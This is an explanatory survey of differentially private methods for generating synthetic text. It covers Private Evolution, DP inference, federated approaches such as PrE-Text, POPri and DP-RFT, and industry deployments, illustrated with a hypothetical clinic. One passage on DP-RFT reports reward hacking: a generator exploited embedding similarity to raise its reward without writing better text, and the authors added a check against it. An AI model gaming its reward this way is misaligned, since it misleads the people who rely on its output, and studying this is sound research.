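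Amin and colleagues use fixed batches, so the model can process each real note once and reuse the result for later tokens. They generated between 2,500 texts (film reviews at ε = 1) and 200,000 (Yelp reviews at ε = 10). Each run took 8 to 48 hours of accelerator time with a 2-billion-parameter model. The runs produced enough text to train BERT classifiers, but the best private fine-tuning still gave more accurate classifiers.

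DP inference did better than DP fine-tuning when there was little private data. Amin and colleagues generated synthetic articles from only 1,024 private news articles, then put 16 of the synthetic articles in a prompt for a classification task. At ε = 1, accuracy was 80.1% with DP inference and 68.1% with LoRA fine-tuning, although the two methods used different generators. DP fine-tuning has to keep the private data safe across every text the model could write, while DP inference has to do so only for the texts it produces.

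The paper also describes a way to generate predictable tokens without adding to the privacy loss. At each step, a noisy test compares the private prompts' predictions with those from a public prompt, which contains no private text. If the two are close, the method uses the public prediction. The privacy loss therefore grows only with the number of tokens drawn from the private prompts. This works best for text with a rigid format. For film records in JSON, a structured data format, it raised the share of outputs in valid format at ε = 1 from 81% to 96%, and the number of outputs from 94 to 893.

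### Clipping around a public prediction

Most of a prompt's scores reflect general knowledge of language, which needs no protection. Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta (2025), in *InvisibleInk*, therefore clip only the difference that the private text makes:

z̄ = z_pub + (1/B) · Σ clip(zᵢ − z_pub)

Here z_pub holds the scores from a public prompt, zᵢ holds those from private prompt i, and B is the number of private prompts. The clipping function limits each difference to the range from −C to C. On hospital discharge summaries, the differences were about a tenth as spread out as the scores. A limit of about 1 left more than 95% of the differences unchanged, while clipping the full scores required a limit of about 8.

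With a smaller limit, a smaller batch is enough to hide each note. At ε = 1, with C = 1 and τ = 1, the clinic would need a batch of 70 notes for each 200-token synthetic note and would get 142 synthetic notes in total. With the 2024 method at c = 10 and τ = 2, it would need batches of 347 and would get only 28.

Vinod and colleagues also keep out nonsense tokens. They allow the 100 tokens with the highest public scores, plus any token whose score is close enough that a single private note could lift it into that group. This typically adds about ten tokens. Building the list uses none of the privacy budget because it depends only on the public scores.

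On the discharge summaries at ε = 10, *InvisibleInk* matched the quality of the 2024 method with about an eighth of the computation. With a very small privacy budget, *InvisibleInk* generates ordinary text from the public prompt, while the 2024 method produces gibberish or nothing.

However, the private summaries added little. Text generated without them had a MAUVE score of 0.69. With 31 private summaries per batch, the score was still 0.69 at ε = 1 and rose to 0.75 at ε = 10. The method beat Aug-PE on this dataset, but these experiments mostly used a model with 1.1 billion weights, and Aug-PE's main advantage is that it can use a strong commercial model.

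*Privacy Preserving In-Context-Learning Framework for Large Language Models* (Bhusal, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) uses public scores more simply, averaging them with the private scores after clipping both. This halves the effect of any one record, but also the influence of the private records as a whole, so part of the privacy gain comes from using less private information.

*InvisibleInk*, Bhusal et al. and *Private PoEtry* (2026) all use the exponential mechanism. *Private PoEtry* applies it to clipped log-probabilities when a model answers questions using private examples. Adding log-probabilities is the same as multiplying probabilities, so a token scores well only if most of the examples support it.

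### Putting similar notes together

A random batch might contain notes about coughs, back pain and pregnancy. Averaging the scores then favours text that fits all of them moderately well, so the clinic's distinct topics disappear. *Clustering and Median Aggregation Improve Differentially Private Inference* (Amin, Avestimehr and colleagues, 2025) showed that the 2024 method has this problem even without privacy protection. Its synthetic Yelp reviews had a MAUVE score of 0.13, compared with 0.87 for a second sample of real reviews.

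To fix this, they put similar texts in the same batch. Private clustering algorithms worked poorly on the embeddings, so they found cluster centres in public text based on Wikipedia and assigned each private text to the nearest one. They then added noise to the number of private texts at each centre (ε = 0.1) and kept only the centres with the largest noisy counts.

The table shows the MAUVE scores at a total ε of 10. The improved set-up uses a model without instruction training and puts two private texts in each prompt.

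| Private data | 2024 method | Improved set-up | Improved set-up with clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles (AGNews) | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| New York Times topics | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.72 |

Most of the improvement came from changing the model and the prompts, and clustering added less. The better prompt contains the private texts without any description of them, so the clinic would not need the careful prompt writing that Aug-PE requires.

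Clustering also makes the prompts' predictions more alike, which let the same team replace the average with the median. If nearly all the prompts give a token the same score, removing one note leaves the median almost unchanged. But if half the scores are 10 and half are −10, removing one note can change the median a lot. Ordinary differential privacy has to allow for this worst case, so the team instead calculates the privacy loss from the actual scores.

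The result is a weaker kind of guarantee, because ε depends on the actual notes and synthetic text as well as the procedure. The clinic therefore learns ε only after the run and can't promise patients a value in advance. Publishing ε could also reveal something about the private notes, because it is calculated from them.

For the news articles, the median method produced as much text at ε = 2.5 as the average did at ε = 10. The two ε values measure different guarantees, so the median isn't necessarily four times as private.

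### Databases for chatbots to search

Many chatbots search a collection of documents and put the most relevant ones in the prompt before answering, which is known as retrieval-augmented generation. If the documents are medical notes, the answers can reveal private information about patients. Making each answer differentially private reduces this risk, but the total privacy loss grows with every question. At ε = 10 per question, adding up the ε values for a thousand questions gives a total of 10,000.

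Mori, Kakizaki and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, instead use DP inference to write a synthetic database once, so answering more questions from it adds no privacy loss. The database has to preserve specific facts, so they first group the documents by common keywords, which they choose using noisy counts. Each document can belong to several groups, and the privacy loss increases with the number of groups allowed. They then privately remove outliers from each group and have a language model write one synthetic text per group.

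This was tested on doctors' answers about 100 invented diseases, which no model could know from its training. Chatbots using the synthetic text, generated at a total ε of 10, named the right disease for 61–67% of patients, compared with 85–87% when they used the real documents. They never named the right disease when they used synthetic text from Aug-PE or the 2024 DP inference method. Private synthetic text can therefore carry facts that are new to the generator, as long as many documents in a group repeat them.

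With one of the chatbots, accuracy was 79% for diseases named in more than 150 documents, 26% for those in 30 to 60, and under 1% for those in fewer than 30. Mori and colleagues regard the failure on rare diseases as an unavoidable result of differential privacy. They also set δ to 0.001, ten times 1/n for a collection the size of the clinic's.

### When the clinic could use DP inference

A commercial API may not return enough token probabilities for these methods. Tang and colleagues relied on OpenAI's API returning probabilities for the 100 most likely tokens. By 2024, Amin and colleagues could get only the top five, so they could not reproduce the earlier results exactly. Five are too few because the method must compare the same tokens across all prompts, and each prompt may return a different five. Providers change these limits, so the clinic would need to check the current documentation.

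Even with full access to the probabilities, whoever runs the model can still read the raw notes. Tang and colleagues suggest using two models. A trusted model on the clinic's own machine writes a few differentially private examples, and an untrusted commercial model then receives them in its prompts. In principle, such examples could replace the 50 donated notes that MAPLE needs, but generating them would use part of the privacy budget.

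The local model may not need to be large. When Amin and colleagues compared generators with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights on topic classification, accuracy with 64 synthetic examples stayed between 91% and 92%. But this was an easy task, and a small model might imitate clinical notes less well.

A clinic that has the model's weights could also use private fine-tuning. Ponomareva and colleagues, who include several developers of DP inference, recommend DP inference only for quick prototypes and short texts. DP inference produces its first examples soon after it starts, and staff who are allowed to read the notes can compare each synthetic text with the batch of notes used to generate it. DP inference would therefore suit the clinic best if its GPU could run an open model but not train one, and if the clinic needed only a few hundred short notes.

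## How is private text made when the records must stay on devices or in an enclave?

So far the clinic has kept all 10,000 notes on its own computer. Suppose instead that the notes are stored on 2,500 patients' phones, four on each, and nobody may collect them. Private Evolution adapts well to this because voting requires sending very little data. A server sends the candidates' embeddings to the phones, each phone compares them with its own notes, and the server receives only noisy vote totals. The large generator stays on the server, so no phone has to store or train it.

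An enclave can do the job of the clinic's computer by decrypting the notes, counting the votes, and adding the noise before the totals leave the enclave. Phones are harder to work with because no single machine may have access to the votes before the noise is added.

### One round of voting across many phones

A round works as follows:

1. The generator writes a pool of candidates. The server computes their embeddings and sends the same list to every phone.
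2. Each phone finds the candidate nearest to each of its notes and makes a list with one count per candidate.
3. The phone scales the list down if it is too long, so that one patient has limited influence.
4. The phone adds a small amount of random noise to every count.
5. The phone disguises the list and uploads it. The server adds up all the lists, and the disguises cancel out.
6. The server picks the winners from the noisy totals, and the generator writes variations for the next round.

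The disguise in step 5 is called secure aggregation. In a common version, each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number for every candidate. One phone adds the number to its count and the other subtracts it. If the secret number is 57, a count of 1 becomes 58 on one phone and a count of 0 becomes −57 on the other. Each upload looks random by itself, but the two add up to 1. Real systems use whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, so the noise must also be in whole numbers.

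Secure aggregation allows each phone to add very little noise. If the total needs noise with a standard deviation of σ, each of L phones adds noise with a standard deviation of σ/√L. For σ = 15 and 2,500 phones, each phone adds noise of 0.3 to each count. This would barely protect a patient whose upload was visible, but the server can only read the total. Without secure aggregation, each phone would have to add the full 15, and the noise in the total would have a standard deviation of 750.

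The protection depends on enough honest phones taking part. If a fifth of them drop out, the remaining shares add up to about 11% too little noise, so each phone should add a little extra. A dishonest server could invent 2,499 fake phones that add no noise, leaving one real patient's votes almost exposed. The research systems below assume that the server follows the rules, even if its operator is curious.

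Step 3 makes the patient the privacy unit. The squares of a patient's scaled votes add up to at most 1, as they do when one computer holds all the notes, so the sensitivity is 1 no matter how many notes the phone holds.

### The first version for text

*PrE-Text* (Hou, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) adapted Private Evolution to text on users' devices. Xie and colleagues developed Aug-PE at the same time for data held in one place. PrE-Text stays closer to the image version of Private Evolution than Aug-PE does. It selects candidates at random in proportion to their votes and uses lookahead. To make a variation, it blanks out random tokens and fills them in with RoBERTa-large, a small model trained for that task, and repeats this several times.

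PrE-Text also keeps the winners from every round. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 then receives three of these texts at a time and writes a similar one, until there are 2 million. This expansion is post-processing, so it causes no further privacy loss.

The experiments simulated 1,250 users. Three datasets came from a jobs site, a forum and a microblogging site, with eight texts per user. The fourth contained comments about coding, grouped by their real writers. The goal was to train DistilGPT2, an 82-million-weight model that could fit on a phone. The alternatives were DP-FedAvg and DP-FTRL, both standard for private training on devices. The table shows next-word accuracy in percent, with ε = 1.29 for the three private methods.

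| Training data | Jobs | Forum | Microblog | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public web text | 69.5 | 65.0 | 65.8 | 62.2 |
| Public web text, expanded by Llama 2 | 70.2 | 66.1 | 66.9 | 63.5 |
| Public web text, then DP-FedAvg on devices | 70.1 | 66.3 | 66.5 | 63.6 |
| Public web text, then DP-FTRL on devices | 70.3 | 66.5 | 66.7 | 64.3 |
| Public web text, then PrE-Text | 71.8 | 67.2 | 68.0 | 64.4 |
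| Public and private text, expanded, no privacy | 73.0 | 68.4 | 68.9 | 68.7 |

PrE-Text did best of the private methods on all four datasets, but it used Llama 2 and the on-device methods did not. Expanding public text with Llama 2, without any private data, nearly matched on-device training. DP-FTRL added 0.8 to 2.1 points to the first row, and PrE-Text added 0.9 to 1.6 points to the second row. The private data therefore contributed about the same amount in both cases, and Llama 2 could account for most of PrE-Text's lead.

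The savings are much clearer.

| Cost for each device | On-device training | PrE-Text |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers downloaded per round | 82 million | 800,000 |
| Numbers uploaded per round | 82 million | 2,048 |
| Computing time per text | 3 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Rounds | 100 | 11 |

A device that takes part in every round of on-device training transfers about 33 GB in each direction, at 4 bytes per number. With PrE-Text, the device downloads 35 MB and uploads 90 KB, and it also downloads the embedding model once. The server does more work, however, because it has to generate all the text.

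PrE-Text limits each user's influence less efficiently than the scaling in step 3. It caps the number of texts per user and multiplies the noise by that cap. With eight texts per user, the exact privacy condition for 11 rounds gives noise of about 84 votes per candidate. But 10,000 texts spread over 2,048 candidates give each candidate only about five votes on average. If a user's eight texts chose eight different candidates, scaling the list would reduce the noise to the equivalent of about 30 votes. The coding dataset allowed up to 128 comments per user, which raises the noise to about 1,340 votes. This extra noise may help explain why PrE-Text led by only 0.1 points on that dataset.

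The synthetic text can also train models too large to fit on a phone. Hou and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 itself on 50,000 of the synthetic texts. At ε = 1.29, its next-word accuracy on the jobs data rose from 51.0% to 52.2%. Accuracy was 52.6% when the expansion started from the real texts.

### Turning votes into training for the generator

Private Evolution discards the losing candidates, although they show what the generator should avoid. A year later, *Private Federated Learning using Preference-Optimized Synthetic Data* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced POPri, which trains the generator on both winning and losing candidates.

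In each round, the server gives the generator 1,800 prompts and collects ten answers to each. Every phone receives the answers' 18,000 embeddings and scores each answer by its average cosine similarity to the phone's own texts, where a similarity near 1 means that two embeddings point in nearly the same direction. The phone scales its vector of scores down to length 1, adds its share of the noise, and uploads the result through secure aggregation. For each prompt, the server then takes the answer with the highest total score as the good example and the fifth-ranked answer as the poor one.

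Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the generator on these pairs by minimising

−log s(τ · [log(Ψ(good)/Ψ₀(good)) − log(Ψ(poor)/Ψ₀(poor))]),

where Ψ is the probability that the generator gives to a text, Ψ₀ is the probability before any training, τ controls how far the generator may move from its starting point, and s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The loss falls when the good answer becomes more likely relative to the poor one. Training uses only noisy totals and synthetic text, so it is post-processing and needs no clipped gradients.

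With ordinary votes, all ten answers to a prompt often get zero, so noise alone determines their ranking. Scoring by similarity avoids this because every answer gets a score. Using the last-ranked answer as the poor example worked less well than using the fifth, probably because a text obviously unlike the private data improves the generator little. If the second-ranked answer were used, noise could too easily swap it with the top-ranked one.

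POPri's main tests used biology abstracts and parliamentary speeches published after the training cutoff of its generator, Llama 3 8B. Each abstract or speech represented one user. The table gives DistilGPT2's next-word accuracy in percent at ε = 1.

| Method | Biology abstracts | Speeches |
|---|---|---|
| No private data | 60.6 | 68.4 |
| DP-FTRL on devices | 61.8 | 69.1 |
| Private Evolution | 66.3 | 70.4 |
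| Private Evolution, then ordinary fine-tuning on the winners | 64.6 | 70.2 |
| POPri | 68.6 | 71.3 |
| Training on the real texts, no privacy | 72.2 | 74.5 |

On the abstracts, POPri closed 69% of the gap between using no private data and training without privacy, compared with 49% for Private Evolution and 10% for DP-FTRL. Ordinary fine-tuning on the best candidates made the results worse, because it trains the model to imitate them as if they were perfect. Accuracy was almost the same at ε = 7, so noise was not the main limit.

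On the PubMed abstracts used to test Aug-PE, POPri scored 29.4% at ε = 1. This was higher than Aug-PE with open models of similar size, but lower than the 32.4% Aug-PE scored with GPT-3.5. On this task, training an open generator did not close the gap with a stronger commercial model, though the open generator, Llama 3, is now old.

With POPri, each phone downloads 7 million numbers and uploads 18,000 per round. This is ten times as much communication as Private Evolution needs, but still far less than on-device training. The server needs about 3.8 GPU-hours per round, compared with five minutes for Private Evolution. Running too many rounds also makes the results worse. The synthetic abstracts were closest to the real ones after seven rounds and then began to cluster together again. Hou and colleagues chose the best stopping point with held-out texts from the same collection, but a real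 project would have to use public text or some of its privacy budget.

Users still can't request a kind of text that the generator never writes. If it writes only English, the phones of patients whose notes are in Spanish have to score English texts, and those scores may push the generator in a direction that doesn't help these patients.

### Similarity as a reward

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), most of them at Microsoft, designed *DP-RFT* for private text held in one place where neither staff nor the generator may read it. The method trains the generator by reinforcement learning. The generator writes a batch of texts, each text gets a score called a reward, and an algorithm called PPO adjusts the generator's weights to make high-scoring texts more likely. The generator can be outside the enclave because only noisy rewards have to leave the enclave.

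The reward for a synthetic text d is its average similarity to the n private records x₁, …, xₙ:

R(d) = (1/n) · [Σᵢ min(sim(d, xᵢ), c) + noise].

One record adds at most c to each text's total, so it can change the list of totals for a batch of s texts by at most c√s. The noise has a standard deviation of σc√s, where the data holder sets σ from the number of training steps (100 or 200 in the experiments). That many rounds would burden phones but not an enclave.

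The noise matters less when there are more records to average over. With the published settings at ε = 1 and batches of 128, the noise per reward is 0.003 for the 75,316 PubMed abstracts, 0.03 for 10,000 BBC articles, and 0.37 for the 725 meeting transcripts in QMSum. Before training, the generator's transcripts had an average similarity of 0.32 to the real ones, compared with 0.52 among the real ones. The noise on a single reward was therefore almost twice the gap that training was meant to close.

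A generator can also earn high rewards without writing better text, which is known as reward hacking. Embedding models sometimes rate different long documents as similar, and training can exploit that. Xu and colleagues therefore added a check that uses only synthetic text. GPT-4o rates how well each text follows its prompt on a scale from 1 to 10, and a low rating sets the reward to zero. For abstracts and news articles, the reward is also set to zero if the text misses the requested length by too much.

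In a test on PubMed without privacy noise, removing the check raised the synthetic abstracts' average similarity to the real ones from 0.47 to 0.56, which is higher than the real abstracts' similarity to each other (0.54). Yet the accuracy of GPT-2 trained on the synthetic abstracts fell from 38.3% to 36.9%. The usual safeguard, a penalty for moving too far from the original model, did not solve the problem in early trials.

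The main experiments generated text with the 3-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5. The table shows GPT-2's next-word accuracy in percent at ε = 1, after training on 2,000 texts, or 700 for QMSum. WildChat consists of chatbot conversations. DP fine-tuning here means training GPT-2 on the private texts instead of synthetic ones.

| Method | PubMed | BBC | WildChat | QMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic prompts, no private data | 33.0 | 33.5 | 33.0 | 24.0 |
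| Aug-PE | 34.6 | 32.3 | 43.5 | 34.0 |
| DP-RFT | 36.8 | 33.9 | 45.0 | 33.4 |
| DP fine-tuning | 41.6 | 39.3 | 47.1 | 42.1 |

DP-RFT beat Aug-PE on three of the four datasets, but DP fine-tuning scored higher on all of them. On BBC articles, DP-RFT gained only 0.4 points over generic prompts. On QMSum it gained a lot, but it scored about the same at ε = 1 as without noise (33.0%). The similarity rewards at ε = 1 were mostly noise, so much of the gain probably came from something else, possibly GPT-4o's check or two extra reward terms that compare the structure of synthetic and private transcripts. The published privacy proof has no separate discussion of these terms.

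With BERT-small as the downstream model, DP-RFT beat DP fine-tuning on all four datasets at ε = 1. On PubMed, the scores were 16.8% and 6%. This gap comes more from the weakness of the fine-tuned model than from the strength of DP-RFT, because generic prompts gave 16.9%. BERT-small was not originally trained to predict the next word, and 2,000 texts are too few to teach it to do so despite the noise added for privacy. With all 75,316 abstracts, DP fine-tuning reached 17.6%.

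Rewarding average similarity may also reduce variety. A synthetic note about a child can get votes from the few real notes about children under Private Evolution, but it gets a low reward under DP-RFT if most real notes are about adults. The varied prompts work against this, but on WildChat at ε = 1, DP-RFT's text had a worse FID than Aug-PE's (0.71 against 0.38) despite a higher average similarity.

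DP-RFT needed less computation than Aug-PE for long texts. For WildChat, DP-RFT took 40 GPU-hours to train and one more to generate 2,000 conversations, while ten rounds of Aug-PE took 100 GPU-hours.

POPri and DP-RFT both change the generator's weights, so they work when records must stay in an enclave but not when the model is available only through a closed API. With either method, the clinic could instead rent GPUs to train an open model, keeping every note on its own computer and sending out only noisy scores. In principle, a commercial provider could run the same training for its customers without adding noise itself, since the preference pairs or rewards already satisfy differential privacy, but a text-only account does not allow customers to train the model.

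### Two contacts instead of many rounds

Phones go offline, so ten rounds of voting can take a long time. Bao, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings*, replace the rounds with a single noisy summary. Their method, Fre-E2T, contacts each phone at most twice:

1. Each phone computes the embedding of one text, compresses it to 20 numbers with a random projection that all phones share, and finds which cell of a grid it falls into.
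2. A tagging server helps the phone turn the cell's position into a random-looking code. The server learns neither the position nor the code, but phones in the same cell get the same code.
3. Each phone sends its code to a second server with a set probability, such as one half. The second server drops codes that too few phones have sent.
4. Phones with a remaining code add noise to their full embedding and split it into two random-looking parts, one for each server. By combining their totals, the servers obtain the noisy average embedding of each cell.
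5. A model called vec2text turns each average back into text, and GPT-2 paraphrases it.

The random choice in step 3, together with the minimum count, makes the list of common cells differentially private. The averages need little noise because texts in the same cell are almost certainly close together. δ includes the chance that they are not, which is about 9 in 100 billion. The two servers must not share what they receive, so different organisations would have to run them.

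On four datasets of about a million texts each, Fre-E2T's output covered the private texts about as well as Aug-PE's, or better. At ε = 4, 71% of the common texts in a collection of instructions (those with at least 100 close neighbours) had a synthetic text nearby, compared with 60% for Aug-PE. However, Fre-E2T is built to keep common texts, and Bao and colleagues did not run Aug-PE in its best setup, since they used GPT-2 and no labels. Without paraphrasing, Fre-E2T's output covered 39% of the common instructions but only 3.9% of the whole collection.

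Fre-E2T's text was less useful than Aug-PE's for training classifiers. At ε = 4, classifiers trained on Fre-E2T's text predicted Yelp star ratings with at best 32% accuracy, compared with 49% for Aug-PE and 20% for guessing. At ε = 8 the gap was smaller, with 45% for Fre-E2T and 51% for Aug-PE.

Most of the loss happens when vec2text turns embeddings back into text. For the instructions at ε = 8, the private steps found 98% of the common clusters, and 95% of the clusters they reported were correct. After conversion but before paraphrasing, only 38% of the synthetic texts were close to a common private one. A better converter could therefore improve the method without changing its privacy.

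Fre-E2T suits a company with millions of users better than it suits the clinic. If each cell needs about 100 notes to be kept, 10,000 notes can fill at most about 100 cells, and rare complaints would never appear.

### What Apple and Google have deployed

Apple has used device votes on synthetic text in a real product. *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* (2025) describes how Apple generates many synthetic emails, such as an invitation to play tennis, without looking at any real ones. It sends their embeddings to a small number of devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics. Each device compares the embeddings with a sample of recent emails and reports, under differential privacy, which synthetic email is closest. Apple can then replace "tennis" in a popular message with another sport and run another round.

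Apple's method is close to Private Evolution, but it seems to add noise differently from PrE-Text. Apple says it uses the same systems as for Genmoji, its custom emoji, where a device sometimes sends a random answer instead of the true one. This protects each answer before it leaves the device, but Apple then needs answers from more people to detect a pattern. For Genmoji, hundreds of people must use the same term before Apple can discover it.

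In 2025 Apple was using the synthetic emails to improve text generation in beta software and planned to use them for email summaries. Apple published no ε and no measure of how much the emails helped, so its account shows that the method can run on real devices but not how well it works.

Google's keyboard, Gboard, combines synthetic text with on-device training. *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications* (2025) reports that production systems for private federated learning reliably train only models with about 10 million weights, an eighth of DistilGPT2's size. A good starting point matters a lot for models this small. In *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2024) had a large model filter and rewrite public text and write new text resembling what people type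 on phones. Pre-training on this text improved next-word accuracy on real Gboard data by a relative 19.0% and 22.8% compared with pre-training on a standard public dataset.

This synthetic text is not differentially private in the sense used here, and doesn't need to be, because the large model never received any private text or votes. It relies on the developers' general knowledge of how people type. Phones then train the small model on private data, with noise. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that Google uses synthetic data with federated learning to improve both small and large language models for Gboard.

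Google also uses trusted execution environments in production to study how people use generative AI. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes the system. A phone encrypts its data and attaches a policy that lists the programs allowed to process it and the privacy settings they must use. A key service inside an enclave releases the decryption key only to those programs. One of them can run Google's open model Gemma, which reads one upload at a time and extracts structured information, such as a topic. Another program sums the results and adds noise. The code is open source and a public log records the approved versions, so outsiders can check what happens to the data.

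This system produces statistics, but a similar one could run the steps of synthetic text methods that use private records. For example, Gemma could label each note for MAPLE inside the enclave, so that no outside company would read the notes. The clinic would need a different privacy unit, because Google's system protects each upload separately and a patient with four notes might send four uploads.

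The enclave could also run the generator. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) proposes running generative models inside enclaves while controlling what their output reveals. A generator in such an enclave could read the notes directly, which would make DP inference possible without trusting the machine's operator. Google's system did not yet support the accelerator chips that large models need to run quickly, though Cheu and colleagues planned to add that support.

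## What does the privacy guarantee cover, and what does it leave exposed?

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one record from the released text, but not what the companies and staff who handle the real notes can see. The clinic could publish a dataset with ε = 1 and still have sent all 10,000 notes to a cloud provider while producing it.

### Who sees the real notes

The table follows the clinic's data through three methods.

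| | Private Evolution | MAPLE | DP inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real notes | stay at the clinic | go to the labelling model | go into the prompts |
| Embeddings of real notes | stay at the clinic if it runs the embedding model | same | usually not needed |
| Exact results before noise | vote counts, at the clinic | label table and vote counts, at the clinic | token scores, with whoever runs the model |
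| Prompts to the generator | generic instructions, synthetic notes | synthetic labels, donated notes, synthetic notes | real notes |

Private Evolution keeps the notes inside the clinic only if the embedding model runs there too, since a hosted embedding service would receive every note. Sending only embeddings to an outside company can still expose the notes, since models such as vec2text can partly turn embeddings back into text. The exact vote counts are also sensitive, so a log file that stores them before noise is added needs the same protection as the notes.

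For DP inference, Amin and colleagues require only the output to satisfy differential privacy. So if a company hosts the model, the clinic must rely on a contract or an enclave to protect the notes in the prompts, and ε does not measure how well either one protects them.

MAPLE's privacy depends on who runs the labelling model. If the data holder can't run one, Chien and colleagues suggest labelling by hand or querying a hosted model with privacy-preserving inference. Labelling by hand would take the clinic about 167 hours at one minute per note.

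### A note, a patient or a secret

The stated ε applies to the privacy unit, which is one record, so a patient whose text spans several records has less protection than ε suggests. This is true of a patient with one long note if each paragraph is a record, and of a patient with many notes if each note is a record.

Suppose a patient has ten notes and the clinic guarantees ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 for each note. Under a general rule called group privacy, the guarantee for k records together multiplies ε by k and δ by (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). For the ten notes together, ε is 10 and δ, the allowance for failure, is about 0.13.

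For Private Evolution, the exact privacy loss depends on how the ten notes vote. The table assumes ten rounds with just enough noise for ε = 1 per note. The last column shows the highest chance an outcome can have with the patient's notes if it would have a 1% chance without them.

| Patient's notes | ε at δ = 0.00001 | Outcome with a 1% chance otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | at most 2% |
| Ten, always voting for different candidates | 3.6 | at most 7% |
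| Ten, always voting for the same candidate | 14 | at most 64% |

A patient with a chronic illness may be close to the last row because her notes resemble each other. Scaling each patient's votes prevents this but gives each note less influence.

The percentages come from the exact properties of Gaussian noise and are lower than ε alone would imply. At ε = 10 and δ = 0.00001, ε alone allows a 1% outcome to become almost certain, while Gaussian noise limits it to 37%. *Making Privacy Guarantees Meaningful in Synthetic Data*, an interview published by the European synthetic health data project SYNTHIA, describes a similar correction in one setting, from a risk of 99% under the standard conversion to 26% under a more precise one. The clinic should publish its noise level and number of rounds as well as ε, so that others can calculate the tighter limit.

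A guarantee for each patient protects information less when it appears in several patients' records. A doctor's mobile number might appear in 2,000 notes, and the guarantee would not hide it. Three siblings' notes might all mention their mother's Huntington's disease, although she has never visited the clinic. If each sibling has ε = 1, the simple rule of adding the values gives the mother ε = 3. Private Evolution is unlikely to reproduce a phone number, since the generator would first have to produce it by chance, but a privately fine-tuned model could learn one that occurs often enough. The clinic should delete such details from the notes before it starts.

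### What even a small ε permits

Differential privacy doesn't hide facts about groups. Suppose many workers at a local factory visit the clinic with the same cough, and the synthetic notes show this. An insurer could then raise the premiums of everyone who works there, including those who never visited the clinic. The guarantee allows this because the insurer would reach the same conclusion even if any one worker's note were left out. Noise that hid every such pattern would make the dataset useless for research.

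The guarantee doesn't protect the clinic's own secrets either. If its doctors prescribe far more opioids than other doctors do, the synthetic notes may reveal this. Before publishing the notes, the clinic has to decide whether it can accept that risk.

A fictional patient can also resemble a real one by chance. If the generator writes about a 58-year-old teacher with epilepsy, neighbours of a real teacher who fits that description might think the note is about her. Differential privacy can't prevent that mistake. It ensures only that the note would have been almost as likely without her record.

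The guarantee also covers only the notes the clinic treats as private in this computation. The generator may reproduce text from its original training data, and the guarantee doesn't protect the people who wrote that text. If the provider had already trained the generator on the clinic's notes under an earlier contract, the generator could repeat them regardless of the votes. Ponomareva and colleagues warn that data holders need to understand every component of a generative model, because overlooking one can weaken the guarantee. They also recommend tracking where each synthetic dataset comes from and how people use it. Without such records, a clinic that publishes a new dataset every year could lose track of its patients' total privacy loss.

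### Costs missing from the stated ε

Published experiments often use the private data in ways that the stated ε doesn't account for. This may do little harm when the "private" data are public restaurant reviews, but a clinic that copied the procedure would overstate how much privacy it provides.

Class labels, which Aug-PE treated as public, are the most common example. If the clinic used the exact number of notes at each level of urgency, someone who knew all the other notes could work out the missing patient's level. Adding noise to the counts would fix this. Noise with a standard deviation of 50 notes would add 0.0002 to ρ, about 1% of the total privacy budget at ε = 1, and would barely change the count for a level with 3,000 notes. The clinic could also avoid this addition to ρ by making the same number of synthetic notes at every level.

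Prompts can carry private information because the people who write them often know the data. A doctor who adds "tick bites" to the keywords may be thinking of one memorable patient, and no one can calculate ε for a person's memory. The clinic could take its keywords from a public catalogue of diagnoses, or ask someone who has never seen the notes to write the prompts. It could use noisy keyword counts, as DPGA-TextSyn does, to keep only the keywords that fit its patients. With the same noise as for the labels, this would use another 1% of the budget.

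Researchers also tune their settings on the private data, as Chien and colleagues did when they chose MAPLE's number of voting rounds. The clinic could instead tune its settings on public medical case reports, which would use none of its privacy budget. It could also try three settings on the real notes and keep the best, splitting the budget between the three runs, but each run would then need about 1.7 times as much noise.

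Testing the result also causes an easily overlooked privacy loss if the outcome affects what the clinic publishes. The clinic could easily account for this by reserving some patients' notes for testing, perhaps 1,000 in all, and keeping them out of the voting. No patient would then be in both groups, so the test could use the full budget without raising the total ε. With one note per patient, a single test at ε = 1 requires adding noise of about five notes to the number of correct answers, or half a percentage point of accuracy.

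Publishing a δ of exactly 1/n reveals n, the exact number of records, which the usual definition of differential privacy treats as private. Rounding δ down to a standard value avoids this.

### What attacks have found

An audit attacks a system to measure how much it really reveals. The proof gives an upper limit on the privacy loss, and a successful attack gives a lower one. Suppose an attack flags a share TPR of the records that were in the data and a share FPR of those that were not. Then

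ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

An attack that flags 20% of the records in the data and 5% of records not in it shows that ε is at least about 1.4. If the clinic had promised ε = 1, this would mean there is a mistake in its proof or software. A failed attack proves much less, because a better one may exist.

Early audits of synthetic text, such as the one by Meeus and colleagues, planted records in the training data of a fine-tuned generator. According to *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026), an attacker who has only a fine-tuned model's synthetic text can identify training records and reconstruct significant parts of some. One of the paper's attacks measures how similar a record is to the closest synthetic texts. Another trains a simple model of word pairs on the synthetic text and checks how well that model predicts the record.

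Chien and colleagues state that the audit by Meeus and colleagues doesn't apply directly to Private Evolution. This is probably because the generator never receives the planted record. The record can only change which candidates are selected, so there may be no copied phrases to find.

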